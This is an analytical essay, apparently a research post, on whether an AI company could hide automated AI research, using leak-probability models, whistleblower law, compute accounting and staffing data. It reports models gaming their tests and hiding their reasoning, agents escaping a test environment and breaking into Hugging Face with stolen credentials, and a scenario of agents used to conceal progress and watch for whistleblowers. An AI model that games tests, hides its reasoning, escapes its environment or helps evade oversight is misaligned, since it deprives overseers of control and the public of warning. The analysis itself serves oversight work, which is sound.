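Companies in other industries also try to keep their research secret, and economists have measured how quickly it leaks. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and they knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. These figures are usually taken as evidence that secrets are hard to keep, but leaks this slow could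 still come too late to reveal a sudden speed-up in AI. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum essay on hidden AI progress, supposes that the critical period might last only a few months.

The figures concern what rivals learn, and rivals may not want to share it. Research automation is also more like a process, which stays inside the company, than a product, which rivals can buy and take apart. But AI researchers often change employers and many know each other, so their secrets should spread faster than those of a 1980s chemical plant.

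### A formula for leaks

Mansfield's averages don't depend on how many people know the secret. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled exactly that, in order to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. Let N be the number of people who know and p the chance that any one of them lets the secret out in a given year, deliberately or by accident. If people act independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody doesn't is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the yearly rate of a Poisson process, the standard model for rare and independent events. The chance L that the secret has come out after t years is then:

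L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

To estimate p, Grimes used three American government scandals. The National Security Agency, which had 30,000 staff, ran its PRISM surveillance programme for about 6 years before Edward Snowden exposed it. In the Tuskegee study, doctors withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis for 25 years, within a health service that Grimes puts at 6,700 people. The FBI, with about 500 forensic staff, knew for 6 years that some of its forensic methods were unsound. Grimes assumed that each secret had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved for p. The result was about 4 in a million per person per year for both PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI.

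These are the results of the formula for circles of 50 and 5,000 people, using the lowest and the highest of the three rates:

| People who know | Lowest rate, 1 year | Lowest rate, 5 years | Highest rate, 1 year | Highest rate, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| 5,000 | 2.0% | 9.6% | 51% | 97% |

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret and on which scandal the leak rate is estimated from. At the lowest rate, 5,000 people could probably keep a secret for five years, but at the highest they would almost certainly fail.

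Readers found a mistake within three days. For cases in which the number of people who know, N, changes over time, the original paper put the latest value of N into a formula that assumes N has always been constant. A commenter, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that the resulting curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. In March, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. The table above is unaffected, because N is constant in it.

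The correction matters if an AI company cuts the number of people involved. Suppose 5,000 people are involved for a year, and only 50 of them for a second year. At the highest rate, the uncorrected formula gives a 2.4% chance of exposure by the end. The corrected one gives 51%, because nearly all the risk came in the first year, before the cut. Even 51% is too low, since the other 4,950 people still remember what they knew.

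A smaller error remains after the correction. Grimes uses 1 − (1 − p)^N, the probability that at least one of N people leaks in a year, as the expected number of leaks a year. Because a probability can't exceed 1, his formula never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure within a year, however many people know. For 5,000 people at the highest rate, it gives 51%, when the correct figure is 71%. The error also makes the answer depend on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, worked in weeks and found that a secret shared by almost 900,000 drug-company employees would have a 95% chance of exposure after 45 weeks. With the same figures in years, the formula gives about three years. The error is negligible when few people know the secret.

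The weakest part is p. Another commenter, Martin Robbins, objected that three cases can't give a general value when one is more than 50 times the other two. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Using the lowest is reasonable for showing that a faked moon landing would have been exposed, but it is less useful for working out what an AI company could hide.

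Grimes names two opposite biases in his estimate. He could only use secrets that came out, which makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. He also counted everyone the NSA employed, which makes them seem less likely to leak. If only 1,000 of its 30,000 staff had known about PRISM, the estimate of p would be 30 times higher.

An NSA analyst who talks can go to prison, whereas an AI researcher mostly risks a job, some equity and a lawsuit, and can often find another job quickly. That suggests p is higher at AI companies than at government agencies. But the doctors and officials in Grimes's cases saw something plainly wrong, while an engineer who sees AI agents running most of the experiments may just think the company is doing well. Conscience would give that engineer less reason to talk, at least until the results became frightening.

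### The record: Q* and the Axios report

OpenAI's history offers a rough test of whether a company can keep its staff from talking. In November 2023, days after the board removed chief executive Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery. Some staff thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") might be a breakthrough, although the example given was solving maths problems at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters hadn't seen the letter, and The Verge quoted a source who said the board never received one. After he was reinstated, Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak".

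The leak was right on the most important point, that Q* existed. According to Reuters, Q* later became the project that OpenAI released as o1 in September 2024, so outsiders had about ten months' notice. They couldn't do much with it, because the reports mixed a real project with the claim that the board had dismissed Altman out of fear of it, and no document let anyone separate the two. An observer at the time could reasonably have become more confident that OpenAI had a new method without changing any estimate of how strong it was.

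By November 2026 far more people were talking. Axios published an account of unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the two main concerns in the Axios account were that reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, can teach models to game their tests, and that the models increasingly hide their reasoning. The sources also described arguments over whether to keep future models internal and whether to keep training new ones at all, and made some striking claims about what the unreleased models could do. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

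The two dozen sources allow a crude estimate of p, the chance that a given person leaks in a year. If 10,000 people at the two companies knew enough to be useful to a reporter, and 24 of them talked that year, then p is about 0.24%, ten times Grimes's highest rate. At that rate, a group of 50 would have about an 11% chance of a leak within a year, and a group of 5,000 would almost certainly have one. The 10,000 is a guess, and more people probably talk to reporters in a year than are counted in one article.

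The estimate may still overstate how likely a real secret is to leak. These people were talking about dangers that both companies had already discussed in public, so each of them may have felt that they were only adding detail to a known story. Their decisions to talk probably weren't independent either, because people talk more readily when colleagues already have, and a reporter with ten sources finds the eleventh more easily. Nobody in the published summaries gave the share of the company's compute that its own agents were using, which would be the best measure of research automation, so staff may be more willing to leak their worries than internal figures.

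### A workforce that doesn't talk

The forum essay's central argument is that AI systems would make secrecy much easier. Its author asks readers to imagine working on a secret military project in North Korea, where researchers can't leave the site for years, take regular lie-detector tests, have every conversation monitored and suspect that news about other teams is false. People work badly under such conditions, but AI agents already work under similar ones. They don't go home, the company can store and read everything they write, and it can erase their memories.

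So a company might have a very small team of senior scientists direct thousands of agents. The essay describes a scenario in which the company moves junior researchers to other projects, so that no visible wave of departures raises questions, and uses AI to watch for whistleblowers. It could also split the remaining staff into teams that see only their own part of the work. This usually slows work, because people can't help each other without knowing what the others are doing. The essay suggests that AI assistants could make up much of the loss if they had access to more information than the people they assist.

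In Grimes's model, this cuts N, the number of people who know the secret, from thousands to dozens. At the lowest leak rate in the table, the risk of exposure falls a hundredfold.

Fifty scientists can direct the agents, but the secret would spread beyond them because other people have to approve the chip budget, run the data centres, guard the model and answer the lawyers. If another 450 managers, security staff, engineers and suppliers knew enough to expose the secret, the chance of exposure within a year would rise from 1.2% to about 11% at Grimes's highest rate. Some of these people work for other firms and have loyalties elsewhere, even if they too have signed confidentiality agreements, as people around data-centre sites often do. However, the company might need to keep the secret for only three months. The chance of a leak among 500 people in that time would be about 3% at Grimes's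 highest rate, and about 26% at the rate guessed from the Axios report.

Employees left out of the inner team also know they have been left out. A researcher who used to train the company's main model and now works on a side project can see who still has access, which meetings have disappeared from the calendar and how long the queue for chips has become. None of that proves what the inner team is doing, but the researcher can still tell a friend or a reporter that something has changed. The AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories had begun to shift in June 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports his remark but cautions that it rests on personal experience. Vague remarks like this would still get out even if the company limited quite strictly who knew about the work.

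One of the essay's reviewers objected that companies have too much inertia, and too much respect for what their employees want, to reorganise themselves this way. The author replied that the objection was fair but minor if the leadership was determined. The objection is stronger while a company still depends on its researchers, and would weaken once the company could do without most of them.

AI agents may reveal more than the argument assumes. The Associated Press reported that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke in with stolen credentials. Unlike an employee who leaks to a reporter, an agent that escapes may leave traces on the computers of another company, which has good reason to investigate and no duty to keep quiet.

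### Why a true warning may not be believed

A secret can survive an insider speaking out. Grimes's model assumes that one leak exposes a secret, but two of his three cases contradict this. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the FBI's forensic tests between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him until the scandal broke in 1998. People had raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, several years before Peter Buxtun's disclosures ended it in 1972. In the third case, Snowden brought documents, and people widely believed him within days.

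The forum essay describes a hypothetical AI researcher who posts that the intelligence explosion has begun. Readers have seen many people overstate what AI can do, so they would probably dismiss a claim that the company's AI was massively speeding up research. The author thinks they would be less likely to dismiss a claim that an AI had caused real harm.

The arithmetic of the previous section shows why. Say there is a 30% chance that some insider would make such a post if the claim were true, and a 15% chance if it weren't, because people exaggerate. The post doubles the odds, raising an outsider's estimate that the claim is true from 10% to 18%. Authentic logs of a model doing research unaided might appear only 5% of the time if the claim were true, but perhaps 0.1% of the time if it were false. They would raise the same estimate from 10% to about 85%. A commenter on the essay suggested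 that a company could hide a real leak by arranging a steady supply of false ones. If false posts became nearly as common as true ones, a post would barely change an outsider's estimate, though the logs would still be strong evidence unless someone forged those too.

Kokotajlo's willingness to lose nearly $2 million is good evidence that he was sincere, since few people would give up that much to spread hype, but it doesn't show that he was right. A warning is also more credible when many people give it. Members of Congress took the Axios sources seriously, even though the sources were unnamed and the published summaries mention no documents. Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. Representative Greg Casar said that the public should hear directly from the employees, which implied that it hadn't yet.

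### What the law protects

Documents are the most persuasive evidence an insider can bring, but taking them carries the most risk. An employee who copies them breaks a confidentiality agreement and may face a claim for theft of trade secrets. US law has an exception for people who pass trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The exception doesn't cover giving them to a newspaper, and it doesn't help much if the company has done nothing illegal.

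The main problem with ordinary whistleblower law is that most of it protects people who report lawbreaking, and no general law forbids a company from letting AI do its research in private. People who signed the 2024 open letter complained that the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

California partly filled this gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and may not use contracts to stop them from reporting either one. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees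 an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover an ordinary engineer who noticed that agents had taken over the experiments. It applies to reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power to act, but not to the press. The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. A report that AI now does most of the company's research doesn't meet that test by itself. It might if the employee also reported that the company had knowingly misled the public by saying the AI's risks were under control, because the act also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

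Congress has considered broader protection in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and would protect reports of security weaknesses, violations of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Grassley tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

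Securities law may already be the strongest protection for some insiders. Federal rules bar companies from stopping anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements broke those rules. Staff of listed companies are also protected from retaliation for reporting fraud against shareholders, and Anthropic's shares were trading publicly by November 2026. An employee who could show that the company had lied to investors about who does its research would therefore have stronger protection than one who could show only that it had said nothing.

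## Blaming a shortage of capacity

If an AI company moved a large number of chips to its own research agents and its staff kept quiet, customers might be the first outsiders to notice a change, because the service could get worse. The company could tell them that it doesn't have enough chips. AI companies often said this in 2025 and 2026, and most of the evidence suggests that it was true.

### One pool of chips

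An AI company can use the same chips to run models for customers, train new models, run researchers' experiments, and run the agents that write code for staff. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource" for every kind of work in its prospectus, but doesn't say how it divides that compute.

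A company can't add computing capacity quickly. It has to book much of it years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. In any given month, extra chips for research must therefore come from other uses or from short-term rentals at a higher price. If they come from customers, those customers may face lower usage limits, slower responses, higher prices, or delayed or cancelled products. The company can then say that demand exceeds supply.

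A company can truthfully say that it is short of capacity whatever caused the shortage. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". The compute available to customers is whatever remains after the company has taken its own share, so a company that reserved most of its compute for itself could truthfully say the same.

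### Shortages on record

Anthropic's shortages go back at least to January 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos that a surge of users over the previous three months had pushed its resources to the limit, according to Ferra.ru's *Вычислительные мощности не справляются со спросом на ИИ* (2025). He promised improvements soon, but by the end of the year the company was short again. Its coding tool, Claude Code, became so popular that Anthropic had to limit free use of its products and raise some prices, according to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*. In December, Amodei said the company's need for compute had become a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that mistakes were hard to avoid.

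Anthropic then signed dozens of contracts for compute and looked into converting old coal plants into data centres. In September 2026 its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, still called compute "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) summarises reports that a month later the company was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor.

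A company inventing a shortage would be unlikely to commit itself to $895.4 billion of compute and chip deals that it mostly can't cancel. The growth figures also fit a real shortage. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute costs were four times as high.

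OpenAI has also been short of compute. In late July, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) described "a compute-constrained world where model demand is growing faster than capacity". A month earlier, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a very fast version of the company's best model, which only some customers would get at first while OpenAI expanded capacity. The fast version runs on hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras, so a shortage of that hardware is only weak evidence that OpenAI was short of other chips.

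OpenAI also shut down Sora, its video generator, and moved the chips to coding and business products, according to Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the chips for "coding" went to serving paying customers, OpenAI's own programmers or both. In May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AI was writing roughly 80% of the company's code. He also stressed the scarcity of compute in interviews that month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026).

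AI companies can also limit usage to save money. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that new usage limits had frustrated many of Anthropic's customers, and links the limits to the fact that AI companies still partly subsidise use. A company about to sell shares has a reason to cut subsidies to its heaviest users even if it has chips to spare.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

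The prospectus gave outsiders their first apparently audited figures on how a leading AI company divides its compute. Anthropic published the total and the cost of serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated the other two lines in this table.

| Compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
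| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Spending on serving paying customers a little more than doubled, while spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, growing from roughly half of the total to two-thirds. A company would show this pattern whether it was handing its research to AI or training much larger models with the same human staff.

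The last line is too broad to separate the two. In one half-year, a company might spend $4.5 billion on training runs, $1 billion on experiments and $0.43 billion on its own agents. In the next, it might spend $2.5 billion on training, $1.5 billion on experiments and $1.93 billion on agents. Its spending on agents has more than quadrupled, but the total is $5.93 billion both times. Customers have lost nothing, so the company doesn't need to explain anything to them.

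### OpenAI's hundredfold figure

OpenAI reported such a shift in *GPT‑5.6*, its launch post of 9 July 2026. The post said that the share of OpenAI's research compute devoted to internal coding inference (running models that have already been trained) had grown 100-fold in six months. It also said that the number of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) used by its internal agents had grown about 22-fold. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* described the first figure as a hundredfold rise in the proportion of computing power dedicated to writing internal AI code. That description leaves out the word "research", which matters because a shift within research compute doesn't reduce the compute available to customers.

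OpenAI didn't say what the share was at either end of the six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. It could have gone from 0.5% to 50%, or from 0.01% to 1%.

Figures that OpenAI published in September make the lower part of that range more plausible. By mid-August, its median researcher used more than $600 of agent inference a day, at the prices it charges customers, and its researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Even if the bottom half used nothing, the average was at least 0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000, or $940 a day.

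For a hypothetical research staff of 2,000, that comes to about $340 million in half a year at customer prices. Running a model costs much less than customers pay, though. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $6.84 for every dollar it spent serving paying customers. If OpenAI's ratio were similar, the agents would cost it about $50 million to run, which is less than 1% of a research budget the size of Anthropic's.

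The real average is probably higher, perhaps several times higher, because some researchers presumably use far more than $7,000 a day. The calculation also leaves out the experiments that agents launch, which may need more chips than the agents themselves. Even so, agents could take over much of the research before the cost of running them was visible in a half-year total.

Customers had little chance of noticing OpenAI's hundredfold rise. In the month it reported the rise, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Terra, a model it said performed as well as the previous flagship at half the price.

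### Telling a shortage from a diversion

A company may set tight limits because customers want more than it can supply, or because it has moved chips from customers to its own research. Confirming that chips are short gives the limits an innocent explanation only if research didn't cause the shortage. Outsiders have three better clues, though each has weaknesses.

The most direct check is whether limits ease when new capacity arrives. Some delivery dates are public. Anthropic expects the chips it rents from SpaceXAI to reach full delivery in December 2026, and Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic aims to double its capacity in 2027, from more than 3.5 gigawatts this year. If a shortage was the only cause, limits should loosen unless demand has grown just as fast. Suppose Anthropic's chips doubled, but the chips serving paying customers rose by only half and limits stayed just as tight.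 Paying customers' share of Anthropic's compute would then have dropped from 27% to about 20%, and the rest of the new chips would have gone to other uses.

The record so far is inconclusive. The relief that Amodei promised in January 2025 didn't prevent another shortage by the end of the year, but customers were also spending far more by then. The third quarter of 2026 is a better test, because growth slowed. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and then rose to $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Understanding AI (2026) calls the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances and suggests that demand may be nearing saturation. The newsletter thezvi attributes it mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's.

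If demand weakened, a company that was merely short of chips should have offered customers better terms. Anthropic did so to some extent. It says Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. A company that was diverting computing capacity from customers to its own AI agents would have little reason to lower prices, except perhaps to keep up with a rival.

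Outsiders can also look at whether the company buys expensive short-term compute. Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links to these purchases. The $5 billion it spent on them was more than half of what it had spent on all its compute in the previous six months. It has warned investors that it may need to buy more, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). A company that only wanted an excuse wouldn't spend so much on relieving the shortage. But Anthropic could move customers onto the rented chips and give its researchers the chips those customers had been using. The purchases are therefore strong evidence that the shortage was real, but much weaker evidence about what caused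 it.

The remaining clue is revenue per dollar of compute. Moving chips from customers to research should lower this figure, because sales fall while the compute bill stays the same. But the figure can still rise if each dollar spent on serving customers brings in enough extra revenue, so a rise doesn't show that customers kept their share of the chips. At Anthropic, revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, paying customers' share of compute fell from 44% to 27%, while revenue per dollar of serving rose sixfold, from $1.14 to $6.84. Together, these changes multiplied revenue per dollar of total compute by about 3.7.

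An outsider should therefore follow the two parts separately. Anthropic attributes the improvement to having booked capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so that its compute bill didn't grow with the surge in demand. That probably explains most of the improvement, but not why serving grew so much more slowly than the rest. The overall ratio may also have stopped rising. In the third quarter, Anthropic's total operating costs rose by about 65% and its revenue by 47%, based on figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Either a shortage that was expensive to relieve or a diversion would have this effect.

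### An estimate of unexplained compute

If a company doesn't publish its accounts, outsiders have to estimate its unexplained compute by subtracting the chips that serve customers from the total. Epoch AI has made progress on the total by converting OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power capacity into about 1.7 million chip equivalents, a unit for adding up different kinds of chip. Epoch AI's published estimates for five leading developers combine research, training and serving, so outsiders still have to separate them.

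Suppose a company has 1.7 million chips, and outsiders somehow know that its customers receive exactly 20 trillion tokens a day. If each chip averages 400 tokens a second across busy and idle hours, it produces about 35 million a day. Serving customers then takes about 579,000 chips, which leaves 1.12 million, or 66% of the total, unexplained. The figures for daily tokens and chip speed are invented, and the chip speed would be especially hard for outsiders to find out.

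A chip produces fewer tokens when it runs a larger model, because each token takes more arithmetic, and the leading companies rarely disclose how large their models are. Its output also depends on how efficiently the company's software uses it. The table shows what happens if outsiders could be wrong in either direction by a factor of 2 about model size and 1.5 about efficiency.

| What outsiders are unsure about | Chips serving customers | Unexplained chips | Share of all chips |
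|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 579,000 | 1,121,000 | 66% |
| Efficiency | 386,000 to 868,000 | 832,000 to 1,314,000 | 49% to 77% |
| Model size | 289,000 to 1,157,000 | 543,000 to 1,411,000 | 32% to 83% |
| Both, with the errors in the same direction | 193,000 to 1,736,000 | none to 1,507,000 | 0% to 89% |

The two errors are unlikely to both be at their largest and in the same direction. If they are independent, a more typical range is about 24% to 85%, which is still far too wide to tell whether a company has moved a tenth of its chips to research agents.

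The range also shifts over time, partly because AI now improves the serving software. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the core code that runs the model, which, together with other work on the same code, cut serving costs by 20%. A separate improvement made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the company needs about 30% fewer chips to provide customers with the same service. In the example, that would free about 176,000 chips, a tenth of the pool. The company could give these chips to research agents without customers noticing, and an outsider who still assumed the old efficiency would count them as serving customers.

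Professional analysts' estimates of serving costs have been far off. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) used data on compute to estimate that the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service, was about 44% in the second quarter. That implies serving costs of 56% of revenue, or roughly $6.5 billion, but the accounts show that the entire compute bill for the quarter was 48% of revenue, or about $5.6 billion. Subtracting the estimated serving costs from the compute bill would leave a negative amount for research, yet about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in the first half of the year went to training, research and internal use. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, for example if PitchBook counted the fees of companies that resell Claude as a cost of the service.

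The prospectus has largely removed this problem for Anthropic. It remains for OpenAI, which has put off its own listing until next year. Even a perfect estimate would give outsiders only a single total for training runs, experiments, agents and safety tests. Safety tests alone can use considerable computing power. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip to run automated attacks against its own safeguards.

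### What the explanation costs

Lost sales are the most immediate cost of taking chips from customers. At $6.84 of revenue per dollar spent on serving, moving a tenth of the compute that served Anthropic's paying customers would have cost it about $1.6 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, assuming that customers wanted all the capacity they got. The loss could be smaller, because $6.84 is an average and a company would start with its least profitable users. Free users would have been the cheapest to cut back, and Anthropic spent up to $640 million on them over the same six months. Outsiders therefore learn more when a company turns away its best-paying customers than when it tightens limits on free accounts, which almost any pressure would lead it to do.

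Shortages also push customers towards rivals, who may keep them. Daily use of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, rose tenfold from early August to the autumn of 2026, and large Anthropic customers such as Meta and Microsoft have been urging their staff to use tools built in-house, according to Hindustan Times. Nothing shows that limits at Anthropic caused either change, but customers who are tired of limits have alternatives. The explanation also becomes harder to believe if only one company gives it. In 2026 the two best-known AI companies both said they were short of compute, which made each claim more plausible. A company that still blamed a worldwide shortage after its rivals had lifted their limits would need to explain why it was still short.

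A company might accept these losses if it thought automated research would decide which lab wins. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, the core of its business plan, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. So investors already know that much of the compute goes to research and why. A company with that plan has more reason to give the shortage explanation to customers and regulators than to shareholders.

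Liability is the largest potential cost if the explanation is false. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so a false statement in its prospectus could be very expensive. A company that claimed a shortage while its chips sat idle would be an obvious target for a lawsuit, and delivery records and usage logs could prove the claim false. A company whose own research caused the shortage is in much less danger, because its chips are all in use. To win, investors would probably have to show that the company misled them about how it was using its compute, and Anthropic's prospectus makes no promise about how it will divide its compute.

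## Blaming cost cutting for a smaller research staff

Outsiders can count a company's staff more easily than its chips. People list their employers on LinkedIn, companies advertise jobs, and US law requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs. An outsider might expect the research staff to shrink if AI were doing the research, and so might be suspicious of a company that let researchers go and said it was saving money. But research staff can grow while AI takes over much of their work, so a company may never need to use cost cutting as an excuse.

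### Why the research staff might not shrink

AI companies divide much of the work between research scientists, who choose questions and design experiments, and research engineers, who write and run the code. Toner and colleagues suggest watching for a company that lays off entry-level engineers while hiring scientists, because such a company may expect AI to take over the engineering soon. A company could also leave junior posts empty and give each remaining researcher more chips. Anthropic's hiring has already shifted towards senior people.

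Headcount could mislead outsiders even without the lag that Toner and colleagues warned about. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes 14 measures of research automation, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explain that until AI can do everything, it makes the people who do the remaining tasks more valuable. Headcount could therefore stay high or even rise.

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours of researchers' time, and AI agents now do all but 10 of them, which researchers spend choosing the question and checking the result. The company needs a tenth of its old staff to run the same number of projects. If the time saved leads it to run 20 times as many, it needs twice as many staff as before. If it has only enough chips to run five times as many, it needs half as many staff. The degree of automation is the same in both cases, but the number of staff depends on how much compute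 the company can get.

Once AI could do the last 10 hours as well, the staff might shrink quickly, but by then the speed-up that outsiders wanted to be warned about could already be under way.

### Reasons a company could give

Chan and colleagues list funding cycles, labour market conditions and strategic pivots among the ordinary reasons for a change in headcount. A company can also say that it is reorganising.

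In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told staff in a memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would be more "load-bearing". Meta spared the newly recruited group building its next large models, and encouraged the people it laid off to apply for other jobs at the company. Nothing suggests that Meta was hiding anything, and its explanation was plausible after a summer of expensive hiring. But a company that had given those 600 people's work to AI agents could have sent the same memo.

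A company that wanted to avoid an announcement could stop replacing people who leave. If 15% of a research staff of 1,000 left each year, about 720 would remain after two years without any layoffs. The company could also move researchers into product teams, which would leave its total headcount unchanged. OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", so counting job titles on LinkedIn might not reveal the move.

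A claim of cost cutting is easier to check, at least if the company publishes accounts. Dismissing 500 researchers who each earn $500,000 a year in cash would save $250 million a year. That is about 1.4% of what Anthropic was spending on compute in the first half of 2026, at a rate of about $18 billion a year. A company that dismissed researchers to save money while its compute bill nearly quadrupled, as Anthropic's did in a year, would have to explain why it was cutting the smaller expense. It might truthfully answer that too many researchers were sharing too few chips. Dismissing researchers for that reason would increase compute per researcher, as automation would.

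Cutting staff has drawbacks for the company. Rivals would hire many of the people who left and gain their knowledge. The former employees would also know roughly how much of the team's work agents had been doing, and they might be less inclined to keep quiet than the colleagues who stayed.

### How reliable stated reasons are

Employers in other industries often give reasons for layoffs that differ from the actual causes. In October 2025, Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts and, in the same note, called AI the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the reason for the cuts was company culture, and not really money or, for the moment, AI.

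Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts layoffs by the reason the employer gives. In 2025 it counted about 1.2 million announced job cuts in the United States, and employers attributed about 55,000 of them, under 5%, to AI. The accuracy of that figure depends on whether employers gave their real reasons.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed firms in its region in August 2025 and found that 40% of service firms were using AI, but only 1% had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months, down from 10% a year earlier. In a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives, which Davenport and Srinivasan described in *Harvard Business Review*, 60% said they had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. An employer can therefore sincerely blame AI for a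 layoff when AI isn't yet doing the job.

Resume.org, a careers site, polled 1,000 US hiring managers, and 59% admitted that they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was received better than financial trouble. Online polls by companies that want publicity call for some caution, but managers had little reason to invent this answer.

Employers may also leave AI out of their explanations for layoffs. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies filing layoff notices whether automation contributed to the job losses. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices, including Amazon, had said yes. Some of these companies probably had nothing to declare, while others may have been telling investors about automation that they preferred not to report to officials.

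AI companies could also overstate or understate AI's role in shrinking their research staff. Crediting AI advertises their product, but fear of government intervention might lead them to understate automation, as Chan and colleagues note. Outsiders can't correct for a company's bias if they don't know its direction.

A cut in research staff is also weak evidence of automation. Suppose that in a given year 15% of companies with automated research would make such a cut, and 10% of other companies would do so for ordinary reasons. These figures are invented, but the gap is probably small if automation can also lead companies to hire more researchers. If the probability of automation started at 10%, a cut would raise it to about 14%, even before the company gave an innocent reason. If the staff didn't shrink, the probability would fall only to about 9.5%.

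### Anthropic's growing staff

Anthropic is an example of how little headcount may reveal about whether AI is automating research. The company amended its prospectus on 2 November 2026, and Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* what it added about its own use of Claude.

| Measure at Anthropic | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | End of 2024 to end of September 2026 | More than 5 times |
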